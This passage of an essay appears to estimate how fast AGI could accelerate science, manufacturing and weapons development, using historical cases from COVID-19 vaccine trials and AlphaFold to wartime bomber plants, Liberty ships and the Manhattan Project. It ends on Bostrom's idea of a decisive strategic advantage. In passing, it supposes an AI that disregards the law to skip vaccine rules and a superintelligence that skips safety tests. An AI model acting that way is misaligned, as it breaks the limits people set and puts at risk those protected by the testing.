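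A third example, the Human Genome Project, shows that people can speed up the experiments themselves. The project finished only two years ahead of its 15-year schedule, but the gain was larger afterwards, when engineers built machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. AI might have found those methods much sooner, but it would still have needed to build and test each generation of machine.

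### A century of technology in ten years

MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse try to calculate how much extra research would compress a century of technological progress into a decade. In their model, technology improves at a rate proportional to

*S*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4)

where *S* is total research effort and *A* is the level of technology already reached. The first exponent is below one because researchers duplicate each other's work. The second is negative because good ideas get harder to find.

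To make progress ten times faster, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, it then has to grow by 40 per cent a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

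They then allow for laboratories and experiments. About 70 per cent of research spending goes on labour, so they write *S* as *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3, where *C* is thinking and *P* is physical work and equipment. If *P* doesn't grow, *C* has to rise by a factor of 620^(1/0.7), or about 10,000, for *S* to rise 620-fold. They expect AI to supply a thousand times that much, so they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

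This formula lets thinking make up for missing experiments without limit. If the two substitute as poorly as tasks did in the earlier bottleneck example, with an elasticity of 0.5, research effort becomes

*S* = 1 ÷ (0.7/*C* + 0.3/*P*)

With today's laboratories, even unlimited thinking would then raise *S* only 3.3-fold, and technology would at first improve 2.5 times faster. For it to improve ten times faster, *P* would have to rise at least 6.5-fold and then grow by 40 per cent a year. An economy already doubling every year or two could probably manage this, but it would be much harder in the first years after AGI, before there were many robots.

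In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a similar problem, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Researchers might run out of useful work to do in parallel, so progress would rise only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times as much effort would then make progress about 13 times faster, even if ideas didn't get harder to find. They concede that on this assumption their case "no longer seems clear".

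They also argue that slow fields needn't prevent a century of progress, because progress is averaged across fields. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance so far that medicine and particle physics wouldn't have to advance at all. This defends their main claim but makes it less relevant to factories and weapons, because a century of progress in mathematics wouldn't by itself produce a better battery.

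### What held up the COVID-19 vaccine

Moderna's vaccine is a good test of these arguments because designing it took only two days once the virus's genetic sequence was available on 11 January 2020, according to Pipeline Review's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*. The fact-checking site Gigafact dates the first clinical batch to 7 February and the first injection to 16 March. The US authorised the vaccine on 18 December (Moderna, 2020).

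| Stage in 2020 | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Design, to 13 January | 2 | Thinking |
| First batch and first injection, to 16 March | 63 | Production, quality tests, permission |
| Small trials, to 27 July | 133 | Immune responses, caution, preparing the large trial |
| Large trial, to 30 November | 126 | Recruitment, infections, follow-up |
| Review, to 18 December | 18 | Checking the data, official procedure |

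The thinking took only two of the 342 days, partly because Moderna had already done so much testing. The company says it had enrolled more than 2,000 volunteers in nine trials of similar vaccines since December 2015. Other researchers had spent years learning how to stabilise the key protein in related coronaviruses.

Biology accounted for part of the rest. Volunteers received two injections four weeks apart. The US regulator, the FDA, then wanted a median of at least two months' follow-up after the second, according to the regulatory news service RAPS. This rule reflected how quickly the body reacts. Peter Marks, a senior FDA official, explained that the most worrying side effects tend to appear within six weeks to two months, RAPS reported. Krause and Gruber (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, also defended the requirement, calling two months the shortest wait that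 could give some confidence that protection would last, as quoted by BioCentury. Slides from the FDA record broad agreement among its outside advisers that the standard shouldn't be any lower.

The shortest schedule that meets this standard is a little under four months: 25 days to make the first batch, 28 days between injections and about 60 days of follow-up. This assumes a huge trial that starts immediately, enrolls all its participants in a day and has enough doses. A small safety trial beforehand, ending two weeks after the second injection, would bring the total to about five months. Recruitment, production, caution and official procedure took up the other six months or so.

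Amodei thinks regulators arguably should have approved these vaccines in about two months. But the follow-up and the gap between injections alone take almost three months, so approval in two would have meant accepting less evidence about side effects or using a single dose.

The trial also had to wait for volunteers to catch COVID-19. By the final analysis, 196 had fallen ill, and 185 of those had received a placebo. That implies 94 per cent efficacy, the figure Moderna gave the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021). With ten times as many volunteers, the same number of cases would have appeared in about a tenth of the time. Deliberately infecting volunteers, as British researchers did in a small study in 2021, could be even faster. Neither method would have shortened the wait for side effects to appear. A government at war, or an AI that didn't care about the law, could ignore the rules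 but would still have to wait for the immune system to respond to the vaccine.

### What AI has achieved in laboratories

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the clearest case of AI replacing experiments. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Determining that shape used to take months or years of laboratory work. According to MacAskill, AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures. Experimenters now add roughly 15,000 measured structures a year to the public archive, and at that rate would need more than 13,000 years to measure as many.

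AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over half a century. Replacing that archive would cost about $17 billion, at a typical $100,000 per structure. Few other fields have anything like it, and there is no comparable public archive of how machine parts wear out. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the original system gives a protein's final shape but not the reason it folds that way, and that it omits details that matter for drugs. A successor released in 2024 also predicts how small molecules attach to proteins, but chemists still have to check whether a drug works.

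Robots can also run the experiments. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders and heat them in furnaces, then an X-ray machine measures the result. Software identifies what the robots have made and chooses the next recipe. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Szymanski, Ceder and colleagues reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The software had predicted crystals in which each metal had its own fixed position, but the metals in the real samples were probably mixed at random, and chemists had already made those mixed versions. The A-Lab team accepted that people could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but said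 its aim was to show what an automated laboratory could do.

The critique casts doubt on the discoveries, but not on the speed of the robots. The mistakes were in predicting and interpreting results. Faster experiments alone would not fix such mistakes, but this is where AGI should help most.

Later projects had more convincing but narrower results. In 2025, Swanson, Zou and colleagues reported that a team of AI agents had designed 92 small antibody-like proteins against the COVID-19 virus. Laboratory tests found two with improved binding to newer variants. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had planned experiments for a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing one protein by 40 per cent. The companies ran thousands of tests in parallel, but they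 had to wait for the results of each round before starting the next.

Progress has been more dramatic where computers can check the results. Genewein and colleagues list an AI system that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can verify. Another system translated a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks.

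### Where simulation can replace a test

Simulation works best where engineers know the equations and can solve them accurately enough. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767 airliner. For the 787, a generation later, it needed only 11, because computers had become much better at predicting airflow.

The rest of the 787 was harder to predict. Flight tests and certification took 20 months. In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries overheated on two of the aircraft, and regulators grounded the fleet for about three months. Boeing had expected a battery to emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but both incidents happened within the first 100,000.

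Circuits are also relatively easy to simulate, but in a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and Wilson Research, only 14 per cent of chip projects had a working design on the first attempt. Logic errors are a common cause of failure, and more thorough checking by AI could catch many of them before production. Improving the manufacturing process depends more on physical tests, since fabs raise their yields by running real wafers.

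Physicists know the basic equation behind chemistry and materials science but can't solve it exactly for anything large. One fast approximation takes about 1,000 times as long to simulate ten times as many electrons, and can be wrong about an important electrical property by a factor of two. A more accurate method takes about 10,000 times as long for the same increase in size, and can still be wrong by several per cent. AI may well find better approximations, but nobody knows how much better. Even a rough simulation can rule out most of a thousand candidate materials, so researchers have to make only the best few.

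Wear is harder still. A standard formula for the volume of material that a sliding part loses is

*V* = *KFs*/*H*

where *F* is the force pressing the surfaces together, *s* is the distance they slide and *H* is the hardness of the softer one. A computer can work out *F* and *s* precisely. But *K* depends on dirt, lubricant and the state of the surfaces, and ranges from about one in a hundred to one in a hundred million. Engineers usually have to measure it.

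Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that to predict what some systems will do, any mind has to perform about as much computation as the systems themselves. Simulation can still be useful, because a computer may go through the steps faster than nature does, and engineers often need only a rough answer.

Designers can also avoid relying on effects they can't predict. A magnetic bearing holds a shaft without touching it, so there is almost no wear to forecast. Thicker parts and lower speeds leave room for error. A superintelligence in a hurry could use many such designs and skip some tests, but its machines would be heavier, slower or more expensive than the best possible ones.

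### Which kinds of engineering would speed up most

The shorter the wait for each result, the more faster thinking helps. These are rough figures:

| Kind of work | Wait for one result | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Software and mathematics | Seconds to hours | Faster thinking |
| Structures, airflow and factory layouts | Hours to days, in simulation | Faster thinking |
| Robot control | Minutes per attempt | More robots and better simulators |
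| Alloys and chemical recipes | Hours to weeks | Automated laboratories |
| Full-size chemical plants and furnaces | A year or more | Faster construction |
| Batteries, bearings and robot joints | Months to years | Better ways to speed up ageing |
| Medicines and vaccines | Months to years | Larger trials and different rules |

Most new machines combine parts that take different amounts of time to test. A robot's control software could improve every day, while its hands could improve only as fast as engineers could test them for wear. If a hand has to last three years and needs three rounds of redesign, testing each redesign for its full life under normal use takes nine years in total.

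Rapid growth would shorten some of these waits, because it favours the short-lived machines in Binder's leaner production methods. A robot hand that only has to last three months could go through three rounds of testing in nine months. Factory owners could put early versions to work and replace them as they failed, so ordinary use would also test the design. This would be harder with missiles, which may sit in storage for decades and then have to work the first time.

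## What past technological transitions show

The B-29 bomber went into service before engineers had finished testing it. Much of the testing took place in combat, while workshops with thousands of staff corrected faults in planes that had already left the factory, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces. The first B-29 flew in September 1942, and the air force accepted its 500th in July 1944.

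Wartime production is the best evidence of how fast people can build things without AGI when they badly want to. Peacetime inventions such as the tractor are better evidence of how long a useful machine can take to spread when nobody is forced to buy it.

### Nine cases compared

The table measures each stage from the starting point in the first column. "At scale" means the 500th plane of a type, about 70 ships a month, 50 bombs, or 100,000 tractors a year. For electric motors, "at scale" means they supplied a quarter of factory power, and "wide use" means they supplied half. The tank, rubber, bomb and tractor figures come from US government statistics. The electric motor figures come from the kind of census data that the economic historian Paul David used in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

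| Case and starting point | First working version | At scale | Wide use | Fastest yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US warplanes designed in 1939–41, from start of design | 5 months to 2¼ years | 2 to 4 years | 3 to 5 years | 222% (1941, all military aircraft) |
| US Sherman tank, from 1940 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | About 1,100% (1941, all tanks) |
| Liberty cargo ships, from September 1940 | 1¼ years | 2 years | 3 years | About 130% (1943) |
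| US synthetic rubber, from June 1940 | Already existed | 3 years | 4 years | About 930% (1943) |
| Atomic bomb, from the discovery of fission in 1938 | 6½ years | 9½ years | 14½ years (1,000 bombs) | About 285% (1948) |
| Ukrainian attack drones, from February 2022 | Already existed | 2 years | 2 years | About 200% (2025, planned purchases) |
| US artillery shells, from February 2022 | Already existed | Target missed after 3½ years | Already in use | About 50% (2022–23) |
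| Electric motors in US factories, from 1882 | 2 years | 27 years | 37 years | About 25% (average, 1899–1909) |
| US farm tractors, from 1892 | Under a year | 26 years | 62 years | About 110% (1918) |

A high growth rate doesn't guarantee that a product will soon be widespread. Tractor output more than doubled in both 1917 and 1918, growing nearly as fast as Liberty ship output did in 1943. But tractors didn't outnumber horses and mules on American farms until 1954. The highest growth rates also come from tiny starting points. American factories made only 331 tanks in 1940, so the first large orders increased output twelvefold.

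### How much a demand shock speeds up production

A demand shock is a sudden, large rise in demand, such as one caused by a war, that makes producers expand much faster than before. Epoch AI compared growth before and after six demand shocks. The first two columns below show the factor by which output grew each year, and the last two are calculated from the first two.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up | Doubling time after |
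|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| First-person-view drones, worldwide | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times | 2½ years |
| US and EU artillery shells since 2022 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 times | 16 months |

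Epoch AI concludes that demand shocks sped up growth 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. Growth sped up far more than that for synthetic rubber and less for drones. The drone figure is for the whole world, and growth in Ukraine was much faster. At first, Ukrainians built first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, in small workshops, largely from Chinese consumer parts. Ukraine's defence ministry bought about 1.5 million of them in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025.

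Epoch AI forecasts growth by applying the speed-up to the growth of today's robots. Output of four-legged robots doubles every 10 months, or grows about 2.3-fold a year. A speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to seven months. For more established products, such as robot arms and drones, Epoch AI gets doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

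The speed-up is an unreliable basis for this because it depends as much on how slowly an industry was growing before the shock as on how fast it grew afterwards. Shells have a higher speed-up than Soviet tanks, although tank output grew faster. Doubling times are a better guide. Once demand surged, output doubled in about 5 to 16 months in every case except worldwide drones.

Even these are averages over several years, and growth was seldom steady. US tank output rose twelvefold in 1941, sixfold in 1942 and by only 18 per cent in 1943. Military aircraft output rose by 222 per cent in 1941, 146 per cent in 1942, 80 per cent in 1943 and 12 per cent in 1944. The 1944 figure mostly reflects falling demand. The government was already cutting its orders that year, and American factories could have made more than they did.

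### Where the extra aircraft came from

American factories made nearly 16 times as many military planes in 1944 as in 1940, which is about the same as doubling every year for four years. The planes also got bigger, so output measured by airframe weight rose 45-fold.

Most of this growth in aircraft production came from adding workers and factories. Floor space grew roughly twelvefold and the workforce roughly sixteenfold, while each worker probably produced a little under three times as much airframe as before. Manufacturers had previously built planes almost by hand, with skilled mechanics adjusting the parts during assembly. Moving assembly lines and specialised tools let them hire people who had never worked in a factory.

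As the United States rearmed for the Second World War, military funding grew much faster than the contracts to spend it. Between the 1940 and 1942 budget years, the Army Air Forces' authority to spend grew 124-fold, but the value of their contracts grew only 23-fold, according to Acquisition Talk's *AAF budget execution during WWII* (2019). In the summer of 1940, disputes over profits and taxes stopped aircraft orders almost completely. Seven weeks after Congress funded 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33.

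New factories contributed little at first. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the plants authorised since June 1940 to build combat planes had produced one, and none reached full production before 1943, according to "Expansion of Aircraft Production", another chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The early growth in production came from older plants, which had been working little more than one shift a day and had since expanded. British and French orders had paid for part of that expansion, and may have brought forward the peak of American production by as much as a year.

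Three shortages then slowed the build-up. Machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal, were scarce until the end of 1942. A bomber plant in Omaha that should have been fully equipped by January 1942 had only half its tools. Aluminium was short until the middle of 1943. Managers and engineers were also scarce. The five largest airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each in 1938 and more than 100,000 in 1943, and they couldn't train supervisors that fast. According to a study quoted in *The Production Record*, the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on the expansion.

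In March 1943 the head of the Aircraft Production Board blamed late deliveries on bad management, while the Army Air Forces blamed a lack of materials. The difference matters for AGI because it could supply any number of managers at once, but producing materials such as aluminium would still require physical work.

The emergency also shortened the development of new planes. Six models that designers began before 1939 took an average of 4¼ years to go from the start of design to the 500th plane, while five later models took about three. The earlier group excludes the B-17, whose orders Congress and the army had held back. Even the five later models took between 19 and 28 months to go from first flight to the 500th plane.

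### Willow Run

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan was the most ambitious attempt to build aircraft the way cars were built. Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, later wrote that he had sketched the plant's layout in one night in January 1941. His team divided the B-24 bomber into 11 major assemblies and 69 smaller ones, according to the Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Sorensen promised a bomber an hour, which established aircraft makers thought preposterous.

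Builders broke ground on Ford's Willow Run bomber plant in April 1941, and the first bomber flew in September 1942 (Mac's Motor City Garage, *Video Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*). The plant completed only 56 planes in 1942 and 37 in January 1943 (SlashGear, *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*). Critics called it "Will it Run", and Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war production, came to see what was wrong. By March 1944 the plant was producing a bomber every 63 minutes (The Henry Ford, *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*).

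Ford therefore took 17 months to produce its first bomber and another 18 to reach the promised pace, almost three years in all. It had money, government priority and more experience of mass production than almost anyone. Its main difficulty was that the air force kept changing the B-24 in response to combat. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, and *Willow Run Bomber Plant* describes how each change required slow, expensive alterations to the assembly line. The company also had trouble adapting car-making methods to aircraft and needed more help from aircraft firms than it had expected.

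The air force responded by letting factories build a standard plane and having other people modify it afterwards. It eventually used 28 modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. This kept the assembly lines moving, but the finished planes needed a great deal of extra work.

The sceptics were wrong about what Ford could eventually do. In 1944 Ford's Willow Run plant produced more than half as much airframe weight as all of Germany. Tesla's plan to make robots in a former car plant may follow a similar course. Output could be disappointing for the first year or two, but that would be weak evidence of what the plant could produce in its fourth year.

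AGI would probably have shortened the second half of Ford's delay the most. It could have worked out the effects of each design change within hours, and general-purpose robots need less retooling than presses built for one part. If Ford had reached full speed on the day its first bomber flew, the delay at Willow Run would have been 17 months instead of 35. Saving more time would have required faster construction and toolmaking.

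### How Liberty ships got faster to build

The Liberty ship was a plain cargo vessel that American yards built to replace ships sunk by German submarines. Its design grew out of plans that British shipbuilders brought to the United States in September 1940 (*The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*, Invention & Technology). The US Maritime Commission chose the type because it was easy to standardise and build, and ordered 312 from nine yards in three months of 1941 (*Relative Efficiency*, archive memo).

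| Ships | Average days from laying the keel to delivery |
|---|---|
| West Coast cargo ships, First World War | 309 |
| *Patrick Henry*, the first Liberty ship, December 1941 | 244 |
| Official standard for Liberty ships | 105 |
| Deliveries in October 1942 | 66 |
| Deliveries in November 1942 | 56 |
| Typical ship, 1943 | 50 |

Nearly all the improvement in building times happened in the first year, and they then levelled off. The first and third figures come from a wartime report in *Time*, the *Patrick Henry*'s from a yard list on Shipbuilding History, and the 1942 averages from the Northern Advocate's *Shipbuilding Record* (1942).

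The total amount of work fell less than these figures suggest. Yards learned to make large sections of the ship elsewhere and weld them together on the slipway, the sloping berth from which a ship is launched. Naval Gazing (2021) puts the typical time in 1943 at 35 days making sections, 40 days on the slipway and 10 days fitting out. The 50 days in the table cover only the last two stages. Shortening the time on the slipway still mattered because slipways were scarce. The *Patrick Henry* had occupied one for 150 days, long enough for nearly four ships at the 1943 pace. In 1943 the yards delivered an average of 3.4 Liberty ships a day.

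Economists have long used Liberty ships as a standard example of learning by doing, in which workers and managers get better at a job through practice. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Peter Thompson (2001) used National Archives records on the yards' equipment and the ships' quality. Estimates of learning changed substantially once he accounted for the equipment. Yards had kept adding cranes and workshops while they built ships, and some completed ships before the yard itself was finished. Earlier researchers had credited practice with gains that came from this investment.

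Some of the measured gain also came from lower quality. Welders in a hurry left flaws, the steel became brittle in cold water, and several ships broke in two. A Navy board reported in 1946 that about 970 of the 4,694 welded merchant ships it had studied, not all of them Liberty ships, had developed fractures. This may have been an acceptable tradeoff for wartime cargo ships. A factory that makes parts for other factories could tolerate fewer flaws, because flawed parts would slow everything built with them.

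Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied how much experience lowered costs across US war production. Normally it is hard to tell whether rising production lowers costs or falling costs raise sales. The war makes this easier because military needs set demand, and production later fell while experience kept accumulating. Using 152 monthly records of labour productivity and cost data on more than 500 products, they attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience with the product and half to a general improvement over time. They summarise Thompson as finding that shipyard productivity rose mostly because of extra equipment.

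That finding weakens the earlier argument that learning curves would make doubling times shrink. Suppose costs normally fall by 20 per cent each time cumulative production doubles, but only half of that comes from experience. Producing faster would then cut costs by about 11 per cent per doubling, and halving costs would take about six doublings of production instead of three. AGI might also speed up the improvement that doesn't come from experience, which includes ideas borrowed from other industries. Lafond and colleagues found large differences between products, so a single learning rate for the whole economy is a rough guess at best.

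### When people had to invent the product first

Shipyards and aircraft companies mostly started with something that already worked, but the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, started with a laboratory discovery. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, the US Army took charge of the bomb project in 1942, and the first test took place in July 1945.

The Manhattan Project's managers saved time by building plants for several methods of making bomb material before they knew which would work. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, ran in December 1942 at up to 200 watts. Less than two years later, engineers started a reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, designed for 250 million watts. It soon shut down because xenon, a by-product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. The builders had included about 500 more fuel tubes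 than the physicists thought necessary, and filling them solved the problem.

The Manhattan Project solved a very hard problem by using generous safety margins and trying several approaches in parallel, but this was expensive. The project cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. The same methods could let a superintelligence skip some tests.

The Manhattan Project produced very few bombs. The United States had 9 in the middle of 1946 and 13 a year later, after many of the scientists had gone home and the urgency had passed. The stockpile reached 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. A crash programme could give a government one decisive weapon within three years, but a large arsenal took far longer.

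Synthetic rubber was an easier case because German chemists had developed the main type in 1929, and American companies knew the basic process. Japan cut off most of the supply of natural rubber in early 1942. US output of synthetic rubber rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 760,000 in 1944, roughly a 90-fold increase. The US programme is the best precedent for building a new heavy industry quickly, though chemical plants of that period were much simpler than a chip factory.

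### Why electric motors and tractors spread slowly

Electricity reached American cities in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. David attributes the delay to the first users changing too little. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts.

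The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, instead of clustering them around a shaft, and put them in cheap single-storey buildings. But this usually required building a new factory while the old one still worked. Electric motors supplied more than half of factory power by about 1919, and David linked them to roughly half of the jump in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

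His account supports Narayanan's view that organisations limit how fast a technology spreads, but it also suggests that this limit would weaken if the economy grew quickly. Fast-growing industries electrified first because they were putting up new buildings anyway. In an economy that doubled every four years, at least half of all factory capacity would be less than four years old, and owners could design it for robots from the start.

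Tractors spread slowly for other reasons, reaching about 4 per cent of US farms by 1920 and 23 per cent by 1940. Early ones were heavy and unreliable, and they couldn't drive between rows of growing maize or cotton until International Harvester brought out a suitable model in 1924. Farms already had horses, which ate what the farm grew. The economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri concluded in 2014 that the slow adoption was rational. Tractors kept improving, so it often made financial sense to wait, and low farm wages until about 1940 made it cheap to keep using people and horses.

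If that is right, the slow adoption of tractors is weak evidence that people would be slow to adopt a robot that repaid its price in six weeks, though it is better evidence about mediocre robots. Owners also have a reason to put off buying if they expect next year's model to be much better, and rapid progress would strengthen that reason.

Artillery shells are the most troubling example of slow growth, because nobody had to invent or adopt a new technology. The US Army was receiving about 14,000 large shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Monthly output reached 28,000 in October 2023 and about 40,000 in 2025, when the target was 100,000. The plants were old, explosives were scarce, and the United States hadn't made TNT since 1986. Manufacturers also wanted long contracts before they would invest.

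The effort was small by wartime standards. The United States spent about 40 per cent of its GDP on defence in 1944 and about 3 per cent in 2023. Urgent government statements are therefore a poor predictor of a production surge. If governments only half-mobilised for a race in robots, robot production might grow at the slower rate seen for shells rather than the rate seen for tanks.

### Coal in place of land

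On the automation view, growth will speed up once machines can replace labour, the input that now limits it. The forum post *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that something similar happened in the Industrial Revolution, when coal replaced land.

Before coal, people got most of their heat from wood and most of their power from animals, and both needed land. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that replacing the coal England burned in 1800 would have taken woodland covering about a third of the country. Steam engines then let manufacturers turn coal into motion as well as heat.

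The post bases its argument on a 2025 paper by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. From 1750, Britain's population, wages and capital stock all grew quickly. If production had still depended on land as much as before, land would have become scarcer relative to everything else and rents would have soared. Rents stayed almost flat instead, which suggests that land had become less important. The post contrasts this with the invention of farming, which raised output enormously but left people just as dependent on land.

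The Industrial Revolution is good evidence for the mechanism, but not for yearly doubling. Productivity in England grew by an estimated 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The whole British economy grew by roughly 2 per cent a year in the early nineteenth century, which was fast only compared with earlier growth. The change was slow partly because coal replaced land while people still had to do most of the work, and the population grew slowly.

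Labour may also be harder to replace than land was, because people do so many different things. The post notes that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. It proposes tracking whether human labour's share of AI's whole supply chain, from chip design to power stations, is falling. This is similar to counting the human hours needed to make a tonne of steel, and either measure would give earlier warning than GDP.

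### Reading the record in both directions

People remember Liberty ships and Willow Run because they succeeded. A list of famous surges leaves out most failures, so it overstates how fast a typical emergency programme would go. In July 1917 Congress voted $640 million for military aircraft, an enormous sum at the time. When the First World War ended 16 months later, no American-designed fighter or bomber had fought at the front. In the Second World War, a new plant in New Orleans cost more than $23 million and had built only two transport planes by the time the war ended.

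The successes also had advantages that robot makers might lack. Most began with a working design, and the American economy had a lot of spare capacity. Official unemployment fell from about 15 per cent in 1940 to 1 per cent in 1944. Aircraft companies could hire two million people, and car companies could switch from cars to military production. Today's economy has far fewer idle workers and plants, although AGI would free many office workers.

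But these programmes all depended on people who had to be found, trained and kept. In 1942 aircraft manufacturers had to hire 2,100 workers to gain 1,000, because so many left. A company with AGI could run as many copies of its best AI production engineer as its computers allowed, and what one copy learned in one plant would be available in all the others. Wartime managers could not do this, so historical growth rates are not an upper limit.

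None of these industries could build its own workers either. The closest parallel is machine tools, which factories use to make more machine tools. US output rose from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942, doubling roughly every 13 months, and by mid-1943 there was a surplus. People still ran all of those machines. With capable robots, this kind of growth could continue after the supply of workers ran out.

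Each surge involved only a few products, which took metal, tools and workers from other industries, and this limit is the hardest to dismiss. According to official figures, the whole US economy grew by 17 to 19 per cent a year from 1941 to 1943, the fastest on record, though some economists think wartime prices exaggerate this figure. Between 1939 and 1944 the economy nearly doubled, and electricity generation rose by about three-quarters.

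In Binder's transition model, energy output first doubles in 4.3 years, which is about as fast as the American war economy grew. The next doubling takes 2.3 years, which means all of heavy industry grows by 35 per cent a year. No large economy has come close to that rate, so the argument for it has to depend on what robots and AGI would add.

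## How industrial and scientific leads turn into weapons

A country that doubled its industry sooner than its rivals would still have to turn the extra output into weapons its forces could use. In 2007 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, prioritised armoured vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and the military fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half (Scharre, *Losing the War of the Future*, Foreign Affairs, 2026). By contrast, the F-35 fighter took more than 27 years to go from its first development contracts to approval for full-rate production.

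### From an idea to trained forces

In an article for the Modern War Institute, US Navy engineering officer Sean Lavelle describes the steps in developing a weapon. Troops notice a problem, someone proposes a solution, and scientists check that it could work. Engineers then design and build a prototype, testers try it out, and factories make it in quantity for the forces. Lavelle believes skilled human thinking is now the scarcest input at every step. If AGI made such thinking plentiful, laboratories, test ranges and factories would become the scarce inputs.

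| Step | F-35 fighter | Armoured vehicles | What AGI could shorten | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to build | 5 years | Over 2 years | Studies and comparisons | Political decisions and funding |
| Design and prototype | 5 years | Similar vehicles already existed | Drawings, software, fault-finding | Making and assembling parts |
| Testing | 8½ years, to the first combat-ready squadron | A few months | Planning tests, analysing results | Flights and live trials |
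| Production and fielding | 8½ more years, to full-rate approval | 1½ years for 10,000 | Factory planning, training courses | Tools, materials, practice |

The F-35's testing and production overlapped, and its manufacturer had already delivered about 1,000 planes when the Pentagon approved full-rate production in 2024. One of the last obstacles was that a simulator, needed for combat tests that pilots couldn't fly on a real range, was several years late. AGI could have written the simulator's software much faster, but people would still have had to check the simulator against real flights.

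The armoured vehicles needed little invention, because South African firms had built similar ones since the 1970s. The slowest step was the decision to buy them. US Marines in Iraq had asked for such vehicles in February 2005, more than two years before Gates began pushing for them. AGI might have presented the Marines' case better, but the Pentagon already had the information it needed.

Most large programmes are closer to the F-35. The most expensive American ones now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors. The Pentagon also has a faster route that should take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. The Army has made three attempts at an augmented-reality headset in eight years, according to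 Legis1, and GAO reports that thousands of the headsets are going into storage.

AGI would help with immature technology, but much of the delay in fielding new weapons has other causes. Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study of eight bottlenecks to military use of AI: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) argues that America's gap in military AI comes from its institutions, not its technology. A serious threat can remove many institutional delays, as it did in the Second World War. Some American warplanes then went from the start of design to the 500th aircraft in about three years. Modern fighters are far more complicated, so AGI would have to save a lot of time just to match that pace.

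Lavelle predicts that military innovation could take "mere weeks" instead of decades. This is believable for software, because a military can send new code to drones that its troops already have. It is much less believable for new hardware, for the reasons Lavelle himself gives. His example of useful feedback from the front is the P-51 Mustang, a fighter that performed poorly at high altitude until engineers gave it a different engine. The first plane with the new engine flew in October 1942, about six months after a test pilot suggested the change, but the production version didn't enter combat until December 1943. AGI might have suggested the engine sooner, but most of the delay came after the suggestion.

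### The case for a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead big enough to achieve complete world domination. He treated having the advantage and being willing to use it as separate matters. The blogger pimpale includes willingness in the definition in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, so an actor has the advantage only if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own and might plausibly choose to.

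The nearest precedent is America's monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949. Some senior officers argued for attacking the Soviet Union while it couldn't respond in kind, but no president ordered an attack. The reasons were partly moral and political. The United States also had few bombs, so even a monopoly on the most powerful weapon ever built didn't guarantee control of a large country.

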